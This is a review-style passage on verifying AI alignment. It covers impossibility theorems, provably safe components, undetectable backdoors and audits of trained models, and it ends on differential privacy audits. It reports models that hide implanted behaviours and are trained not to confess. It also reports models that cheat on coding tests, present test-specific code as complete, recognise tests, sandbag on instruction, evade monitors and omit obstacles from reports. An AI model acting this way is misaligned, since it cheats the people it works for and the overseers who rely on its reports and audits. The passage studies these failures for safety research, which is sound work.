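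Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can have all three of the following properties, although each pair is possible:

- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It runs in a reasonable time.

Some solvers have the first two properties for simple requirements on small networks, but they can take exponentially long. Faster tools calculate limits on a network's outputs for a bounded region of inputs, but certify nothing outside that region. A program that calls every system aligned is fast and never rejects an aligned one, but it is useless.

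Agarwal proves that a fast and sound procedure must reject some aligned systems, but the proof assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by trying inputs. The result therefore applies to testing and doesn't cover proofs that start from the weights. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output except on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart. Somebody who can read the system's code only has to compare θ with 0.05.

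### Agents that halt by design

If nobody can check arbitrary systems, developers could restrict themselves to systems they can check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose starting from parts that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way then has the property.

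The main example is halting, which means finishing after a finite number of steps. One layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers halts. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never halt, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly might not either. A counter that stops the system after a set number of steps solves both problems.

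If a system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, somebody could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output. A 100-character message at 8 bits per character has 800 bits, so there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible messages. Melo and colleagues accept that such exhaustive testing is intractable and suggest filtering the system's outputs instead. They also concede that halting doesn't make a system aligned, but only makes it possible for a procedure to decide whether it is. The title of their 2025 *Scientific Reports* version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is accurate in this narrow sense, but it could easily mislead a reader who takes "resolve" to mean that anyone can now do the checking.

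Building from proven parts works well for proving that a program halts, because a sequence of steps that each finish will also finish. Harmlessness often doesn't carry over this way. A program that reads a patient's records and one that posts text online may each be harmless, but running the second on the output of the first publishes the records.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the verification problem. Exhaustive search could in principle check one fixed finite system, but the check can be PSPACE-hard, like deciding whether a better plan exists in logic-based planning. And no procedure can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita thinks developers need this broader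 guarantee because a system that modifies itself could become any of those configurations.

However, a real system runs on hardware with limited memory, so its developers need a guarantee only for the finitely many configurations that fit in that memory. Checking them all may take too much computation to be practical, but the problem is no longer undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will survive the program's next self-modification. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only self-modification methods that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose an agent may rewrite its planner but not the filter that vetoes forbidden actions. The agent keeps changing,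 but one proof about the filter covers every later version. Jilk recommends filters partly for this reason. He warns that the filter must also forbid tampering with itself, and that it may be hard to specify exactly which actions count as tampering.

### Tampering that no efficient check can find

Reading a model's weights doesn't always reveal what somebody has done to them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, which let whoever planted them control a model's output by slightly changing its input. They imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on the bank's accuracy tests, but the firm can secretly sell applicants advice on small changes to their applications that will get their loans approved.

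Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm solves certain problems, either about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. Researchers generally believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The result covers only particular training methods, and the neural networks it covers have a single hidden layer, although *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) deals with deeper ones. A similar result holds for any model if inspectors can only try inputs and can't see the weights.

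Suppose an efficient checker examines only the finished model and certifies that no slight change to an input can reverse its decision. If the checker is never wrong, it must reject every backdoored model. But it can't tell backdoored models of these kinds from honestly trained ones, so it must also reject nearly all the honestly trained ones.

The theorem is about deliberate tampering by somebody who knows the relevant cryptography. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces faults as well hidden as these, or that a trainer who wants an easily verified model can't make one.

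### A short test of an agent's values

The impossibility results concern checkers that must handle a very wide range of systems. With stronger assumptions about the agent, a few questions can be enough to check it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a test like a driving test, where the same short list of questions works for any robot.

They measure alignment by how much reward the robot would lose by the human's standards. Let R be the human's reward function. From a starting state s, let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy could expect, and let Vᵖ(s) be the total that the robot's policy p would expect. The robot is ε-aligned if

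V*(s) − Vᵖ(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

If ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned and always does as well as possible by the human's standards. A larger ε allows some violations. For example, if breaking a rule loses 50 points and ε is 1, an ε-aligned robot could break the rule up to 2% of the time.

In one example, a robot crosses an island divided into squares. The human gives 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. The robot has its own values for these three things, which the human doesn't know. The test consists of two questions, each asking the robot to choose between two routes:

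1. Would it rather finish at the goal or cover more land?
2. Would it rather cross land or water?

Each correct answer rules out some of the values the robot might have. Under any values that remain after both answers, the robot's best route from every square is also best for the human. Two correct answers are therefore enough to certify the robot's behaviour on the entire island.

The general method works in the same way. Brown and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot both recognise, such as land and water. If w is the list of the robot's weights, and d is the better route's features minus the worse route's, a correct answer shows that w · d > 0. A computer can drop any question whose inequality follows from the others.

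This conclusion holds only if the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses actions that maximise its own reward function. Without that assumption, a robot could answer both questions correctly and then walk into the water. Brown and colleagues note that rationality alone excludes no behaviour, because any behaviour maximises a reward function that is zero everywhere. The test therefore also relies on the robot's answers and actions coming from the same reward function.

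Even this proof about one finished agent depends on that premise about the robot's design, which the questions can't establish. Engineers could establish it if they had built the robot to use one explicit reward function both to plan its actions and to answer questions. Nobody has established it for a language model, which may have learned what to say about its values separately from how to act.

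Exact certification is impossible if testers can only ask which action the robot would take in chosen situations, because a robot that acts partly at random might do something else next time. Brown and colleagues therefore tried approximate tests. In randomly generated grids, the best method of choosing situations produced almost perfectly accurate tests. In a driving simulator, they used a simulated human's preferences to build tests in which robots compared routes. The best of these tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate in a small pilot study.

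They also proved that a tester can use two questions to certify a rational agent across infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards. However, the tester has to be able to construct any environment, and each answer has to reveal everything the agent would do in it.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

A proof that starts from a network's weights doesn't need to assume that the network is rational. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs of this kind for a very small version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each main model had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 models from different seeds, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

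Researchers first worked out how one model did the task. It paid much more attention to larger numbers, then copied the number that received the most attention. They used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure.

Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a particular calculation, C, never overestimates the accuracy of any model M with this architecture:

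C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every M.

The other is the calculation, carried out on one model's weights. The general argument is a universal claim, so the researchers could reuse it for all 151 models, but they had to repeat the calculation for each one. If a seed had produced a model that did the task another way, the calculated figure might have been too low to be useful, but it would still have been correct.

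The table shows the results for four of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Standard deviation between models | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.92% | 0.15 points | about 140 trillion |
| Use the model's basic structure | 95.3% | 0.9 points | about 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 3.3 points | about 2 million |
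| The same, with cruder estimates of error | 34.9% | 8.0 points | about 2 million |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than trying all 16.8 million sequences. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It relies on a proof that if a model of this kind is right on the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on the more complicated ones made from the same numbers. The strategies that use even less computation ignore more of the model's detail, and each simplification lowers the accuracy that can be proved.

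These bounds are on average accuracy, so a model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 sequences, and the proof doesn't show which ones. Only the strategy that tries every sequence could show that a model is never wrong.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that errors compound. When part of a network has no known explanation, the proof has to assume that small errors in that part combine in the worst possible way. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, 50 layers could multiply it by about 10¹⁵, even if the error stays tiny in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem with only one layer. When they approximated several of its components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation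 of why errors in a network don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical errors.

### Proofs for inputs of every size

Trying every input is possible only if there are finitely many. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) proves that some trained components are correct on inputs of any size. In one test, a language model with 7 billion weights read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and a small component combined them to work out whether one person was another's ancestor. The component was trained on lists of at most 16 statements. Together, the two answered every test question correctly on lists of up to 1,000 statements, where the language model alone was right 44% of the time.

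Mohsenvand designed the component's behaviour to be easy to analyse. The component passes over the statements repeatedly, recording only yes-or-no facts about pairs of names and never erasing any. A finite table therefore describes everything it can do, and two checks on that table cover lists of every length.

One check rules out false claims of ancestry. If Maria is not Tom's ancestor, the family can be divided into Maria's descendants and the rest, which includes Tom. The check uses a small template with just these two kinds of people. Any fact that the component records about a real family has a counterpart in the template, so if the component returns "no" on the template, it also returns "no" for every family in which Maria is not Tom's ancestor, however large.

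The other check rules out missed ancestors. Extra statements can only add facts, so they can't stop the component from finding a chain it would find without them. The check also confirms that each pass can join two shorter chains, which roughly doubles the length the component can handle, so a chain of 1,000 statements needs about ten passes plus a small fixed number.

The component learned its task in 23 of 28 training runs, and the checks proved all 23 components correct. The proof assistant Lean also confirmed the proofs for nine of them. Mohsenvand widened the argument three times after seeing which correct components it had missed, but the changes only added valid ways to prove a component correct.

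The checks also rejected the components from the other five runs. One of these had been right on all 3,000 random lists when there was no limit on the number of passes. In use the number is limited, and this component needed two passes for every statement in a chain, so at the limit it was wrong on chains of only four statements. Random tests under the same limit would probably have exposed the fault too, so this is weak evidence that proofs catch failures too rare for testing to find. It does show that an agent can pass thousands of tests and still fail in use if the conditions are different.

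Five runs failed, so the training method does not always produce a correct component. But a developer who releases only the components that pass the checks has a method that always yields a correct one. Retraining until a component passes wouldn't weaken this guarantee, though it would weaken one based on a statistical safety test.

The guarantee assumes that no one in the list is their own ancestor, that each statement and each question names two different people, and that the component receives the right facts. The language model supplies those facts, and the proof establishes nothing about its accuracy, just as the proofs about rule-based agents establish nothing about the accuracy of a robot's sensors. The 7-billion-weight model misread only two of 24,192 simple test sentences. In stories written by crowd workers, it read about 89% of the stated family relations correctly, but it also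 named a relation for 31% of the pairs whose relation the story didn't state. The proofs also don't cover the version of the component that Mohsenvand used for those stories.

### The distance to frontier models

Frontier models are many millions of times larger than the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, and the number of possible inputs grows even faster than the number of weights. Extending their task from four numbers to twenty would multiply the number of sequences by about 8 × 10²⁸, and language model prompts routinely contain thousands of words.

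A proof about a network applies to a mathematical description of it, which may differ from the program that runs. Rounding, data preparation and specialised hardware can introduce differences. *TorchLean* (2026) lets developers define, run and verify a network within Lean, so that they can state and check assumptions about these differences along with the proof.

Guaranteed Safe AI faces a specification problem that faster computers and better proof methods would not remove. A short formula defines the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an equally precise definition of helping with a crime. Proofs are more promising for narrow conditions, such as never making a payment without approval, and for small components that control whether a larger model's decisions take effect.

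## Audits of one trained agent by questioning and inspection

Developers and outside assessors have no proof that a frontier model follows its principles, so they search for situations in which it doesn't. In an audit, they question the model, often while posing as different kinds of user, and give it simulated tasks, such as a coding job it could finish by cheating. Auditors with access to the weights can also inspect the model's internals, for example with tools that translate its activity into words.

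### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Auditors can disprove a claim that an agent complies by finding one violation, but an audit that finds none covers only the situations they tried. For a language model, those are a tiny share of the possible situations. Access to the weights doesn't remove this limit, because even an inspector who has them can't detect some deliberate tampering.

Auditors can often check a specific suspicion quickly, but they have to think of it first. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that works only for the known test cases and presents it as a complete solution. A tool for inspecting the model's internals pointed an automated investigator to features connected with competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and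 missed the cheating, though giving the model one impossible problem might have exposed it.

An agent's confession to a fault is weaker evidence of that fault than an observed violation. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads.

### How often audits find known faults

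To measure how reliable audits are, researchers need models whose faults they already know. AuditBench provides 56 such models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, which it rarely discloses when asked. Some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, some invent citations about AI safety, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally.

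The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and records of simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
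| Conversation and a tool that makes the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The two best tools in the table use another language model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the texts itself, it never used the tool in two-thirds of its investigations, and it did no better than with conversation alone. Extra evidence could also distract the investigator. When it had the records of simulated scenarios, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it pursued ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise.

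The success rates overstate a real auditor's performance in one respect, because an auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which was right. They also don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, since all 56 models have an implanted behaviour.

It is unclear whether faults in real models are easier or harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make implanted behaviours easier to detect than faults that develop more diffusely. But a more capable investigator might find more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two earlier exercises. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

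Success also depended strongly on how the models had been trained. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

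The difference is even larger for the best tool, which averaged 58% overall. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, this implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. How much an audit can find therefore depends partly on the training method, and an auditor who knows nothing about the training can't say how reliable the audit was. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups best resembles future frontier models, and they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

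### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose that, before an audit, the probability that a model has a serious fault is p. The audit finds a share d of such faults and never reports one in a sound model. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 models are faulty. An audit that catches 35.5% of faulty models finds 71 and passes the other 129, along with the 800 sound models. The probability that a model with a clean audit is faulty is then 129/929, or 13.9%. An audit that catches 58% passes 84 faulty models, which lowers the probability to 9.5%.

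| Probability of a fault before the audit | After a clean audit that finds 35.5% of faults | After a clean audit that finds 58% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 30% |
| 20% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

A clean audit should therefore lower suspicion, but not by much. If an audit finds a share d of faults, a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d, so the audit must find 90% of faults to cut the odds to a tenth. With AuditBench's best tool, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion to about 4% for a fault learned from documents, but only to about 15% for one learned from demonstrations.

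False alarms make a clean result even less reassuring. If the audit that finds 35.5% of faults also reported a fault in 20% of sound models, 640 of the 800 sound models would pass. The probability of a fault after a clean audit would then be 129/769, or 16.8%.

Repeating an audit helps less than it might seem to, because some faults are much harder to find than others. If each of five audits had an independent 35.5% chance of finding a fault, all five would miss it 11% of the time, and five clean results would reduce a 20% probability that the agent has a fault to 2.7%. Suppose instead that each audit has a 70% chance of finding a fault if it is one of the easier half, and a 1% chance if it is one of the harder half. The average chance is still 35.5%, but five audits would miss 48% of faults, and five clean results would reduce the 20% probability only to about 11%.

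AuditBench suggests that a realistic audit finds some faults much more often than others. With conversation alone, the investigator identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 investigations, but models that defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With records of simulated scenarios, the figures were 37 and 41. The records lowered the overall success rate, but they would be a better choice for a second audit than more conversation because they help find different faults.

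The formula also applies only if the developer hasn't altered the model in response to the audit. If the developer fixes whatever the audit finds and repeats it until the result is clean, the remaining faults will mostly be kinds the audit is bad at finding. The value of d should therefore be lower for the last audit than for the first.

### Models that recognise tests

An audit is informative only if the model would behave much the same way in use as it does in the audit. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often failed to mention known obstacles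 when reporting on their work.

Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't confirm this, since they would be similar whether behaviour had stayed the same or had got worse and the model had hidden the change by recognising more tests.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the news site Forkast, when the model reasoned at length, Apollo saw signs in 41.1% of samples that the model recognised it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, according to Transformer, another news site.

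Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations that it believes are real, and auditors give it 200 such situations as tests. If it recognised a random 41% of them as tests, it would still misbehave in about 12 of the rest, and the auditors would catch it. If it recognised all 200 and behaved well in each, its audit would be as clean as a sound model's, so the result would give no reason to change the estimate of p. The audit's usefulness therefore depends mostly on whether the model recognises the particular tests that would expose it. These may well be the easiest to recognise, because a situation designed to tempt a model often looks contrived.

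The measured rate of test recognition may also be too low. Auditors usually detect recognition by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models. But a model that recognises a test hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" only for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test.

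Auditors can respond by making tests more like real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in a simulation. The model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Tasks taken from real use give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, so this comparison is probably more trustworthy than one based on invented dilemmas. But ordinary coding work may rarely offer a strong temptation to misbehave, and the flags count only misbehaviour that a person or program noticed. The result supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on such tasks, which is weaker than the claim that it follows any particular principle.

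Another reply is to inspect the model's internals, where recognition might be visible even if the model never mentions it. The need for this is growing. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra therefore calls for ways of auditing alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

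AuditBench gives only modest support for inspection so far. On models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions, tools that use the model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method, they lowered it by an average of 3.8 percentage points. AuditBench doesn't measure how well these tools would expose a model that behaves well only in tests, because none of its 14 implanted behaviours is of that kind.

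### What a system card covers

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. The alignment chapter of GPT-6 Astra's card includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and how it behaves in realistic workplaces. It also includes outside tests by Apollo and UK AISI. Another chapter covers how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

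Nearly all these results concern one model. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, and training can't have fitted the model to those.

Some of the figures are estimates of a rate. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in one of OpenAI's automated tests. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

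The results may also not apply to the product people use. OpenAI tests how its model handles harmful requests without the surrounding safeguards, to check that the model behaves well on its own. This shows what the model contributes, but a model with different instructions, tools and safeguards is in effect a different agent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical services built on one model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. Tests of the model alone could not detect this difference.

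Testers can't fill this gap by studying the surrounding software alone either. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three frontier models the same instructions to help users check their answers, one model rose to the top of the scale and another didn't change measurably. So an audit of the agent in use has to examine the model and its software together.

Outside assessors have often studied single models too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) had planned to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This refutes any claim that the model never cheats,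 however OpenAI trained it. METR adds that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the measured rate depends partly on the test.

### Assessors inside the companies

A finished model contains little evidence about how its developer found and fixed earlier problems, or about what training rewarded. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies let outside evaluators assess their training pipelines and processes as well as their finished models. The evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

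Anthropic started first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give this kind of access to a six-member METR team. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants assessors to see the unpublished information and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can redact confidential information.

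METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Its conclusion is about the company and doesn't show whether any particular Claude model follows a principle. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took the same approach to several developers. METR planned to repeat that assessment periodically instead of tying it to model releases.

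In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

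| Assessment | What its conclusions concern |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | One model |
| Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra | One model |
| METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run and the versions of the model saved during it |
| Apollo's study of whether strong tests can elicit subversion | The models it tests |
| Apollo's study of whether training encourages subversion | OpenAI's training process |
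| Transluce's review of alignment tests | OpenAI's testing process |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | The company |

Conclusions about a process can change how people should read an audit of a single model. If Apollo finds that training encouraged subversion, that is a reason for a higher starting p for every model trained that way, including models with clean audits. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests are poor at detecting deception, then d is low for those tests, and a good score in a system card is less reassuring. Neither conclusion would show that a particular model is faulty. A favourable conclusion from Apollo also wouldn't show that a model is sound, because training can produce behaviour that it never rewarded.

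All these assessors work under restrictions. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that.

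Companies can also redact evidence. In its November report, METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose how much was redacted, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights to explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

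Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the assessor's judgement, so the assessor's independence matters more than it would in an audit that others could repeat. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't show that its conclusions are wrong, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol was unflattering to OpenAI. But the finding in that report rests on specific acts of cheating that METR could describe in public, whereas an assessor's favourable conclusion about a company may rest mostly on evidence that nobody else can check.

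## Connecting results about the method to the agent in use

A guarantee about a training method covers the model in use only if the training code does what the theorem assumes, the model came from that code and the stated data, and nobody has since changed the model in a way the guarantee doesn't allow. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records with a method that provably hides each patient's contribution. Even though the theorem is correct, the patients lose this protection if the code adds too little noise, if the hospital deploys a model it trained some other way, or if an engineer later fine-tunes the model on the raw records.

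### Differential privacy

The hospital's guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the outcome of training. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take a randomised method M and two data sets, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes one extra person's data. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

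P(M(x) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(x′) is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 4, up to about 55 times.

Both sides of the inequality are probabilities across possible runs, so differential privacy is a property of a method, not of a single model. For example, a survey satisfies the definition with ε = 1 if each person reports the truth with probability 73% and the opposite otherwise. By chance, everyone might report the truth, and the resulting list would be identical to one made by simply publishing everyone's true answers. People could plausibly deny their listed answers only if the list came from the survey, but an auditor who had only the list couldn't tell which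 procedure had produced it.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, it picks a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the weights. It scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, adds random noise, and updates the weights. The scaling limits each person's influence, and the noise hides most of what remains. A theorem gives values of ε and δ for the method, based on the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

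### Bounds from proofs and from audits

The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the method can leak, and an audit gives a lower bound. In a traditional audit, auditors train many models, some with a particular record and some without it, and try to guess from each model whether the record was included. Suppose they guess "included" for 40% of the models trained with the record and 2% of those trained without it. That guess is 20 times as likely when the record is present, so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, ignoring δ and sampling error. An upper bound of 8 from the theorem would be consistent with this result, but an upper bound of 1 would contradict it, which would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

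Traditional audits take hundreds of training runs, but Steinke and colleagues found a way to use only one. The auditors choose, say, 1,000 examples and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, they guess how each coin landed. If the method meets its claimed guarantee, with ε equal to 1 and δ equal to zero, they should be right at most 73.1% of the time on average. If they guess 770 correctly, they can reject the claim with 95% confidence. This single run can support a conclusion about the method because it contains 1,000 separate coin tosses.

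Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, with access to its weights throughout training. The privacy theorem for DP-SGD guaranteed that ε was at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. These results are consistent, but they don't show whether the theorem overstates the leakage or the audit misses some of it.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show what such an audit can miss. They describe three methods that satisfy the definition for no finite ε, yet look almost perfectly private to an auditor who sees one run:

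- A method that publishes one randomly chosen person's record. The auditor learns one answer and nothing about the others, so accuracy over many guesses is close to 50%.
- A method that publishes everybody's records with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%.
- A method that publishes only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Somebody who knew all the other answers could work out the last one, but the auditor doesn't know them.

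The method that occasionally publishes everything fails like method B, rarely but completely, so any audit with only a few runs will probably miss it. Traditional audits can expose all three methods if they use enough runs. For DP-SGD, Keinan and colleagues think the main obstacle is that the same weights combine the effects of many people's data.

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, improve a different part of the procedure by drawing a stronger conclusion from the same guesses. Earlier one-run audits left a gap between the two bounds whenever δ was above zero, even where researchers knew the upper bound was exact. The new analysis closes this gap for several standard methods. It doesn't improve the guesses, so a one-run audit is still more useful for exposing a mistake than for ruling one out.

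### Mistakes in privacy software

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Its tool runs a program on two data sets that differ by one person's record, using the same random numbers. In the second run, it replaces the output of each noise-adding step with the output from the first run. Everything the program does with those outputs should then be the same in both runs, so any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the code assumed when it chose the amount of noise.

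| Library | What the code did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Capped extreme values, then used the uncapped data by mistake | Too little noise to hide an unusual person |
| Synthcity | Used a formula that gives zero noise at one setting | Released the true value |
| MOSTLY AI | Ran two private calculations but counted the cost of one | Real ε up to twice the reported figure |
| Opacus | Used the exact number of training records | Leaked the size of the data set, which matters when it is small |
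| Private-PGM | Underestimated one person's effect on a score | Too little noise |

Most of these mistakes were in the code around the noise-adding steps, not in the steps themselves. The original research code for Private-PGM had the right value, and developers apparently introduced the mistake when they moved the algorithm into a new package. A correct proof and first version were therefore not enough to protect later users.

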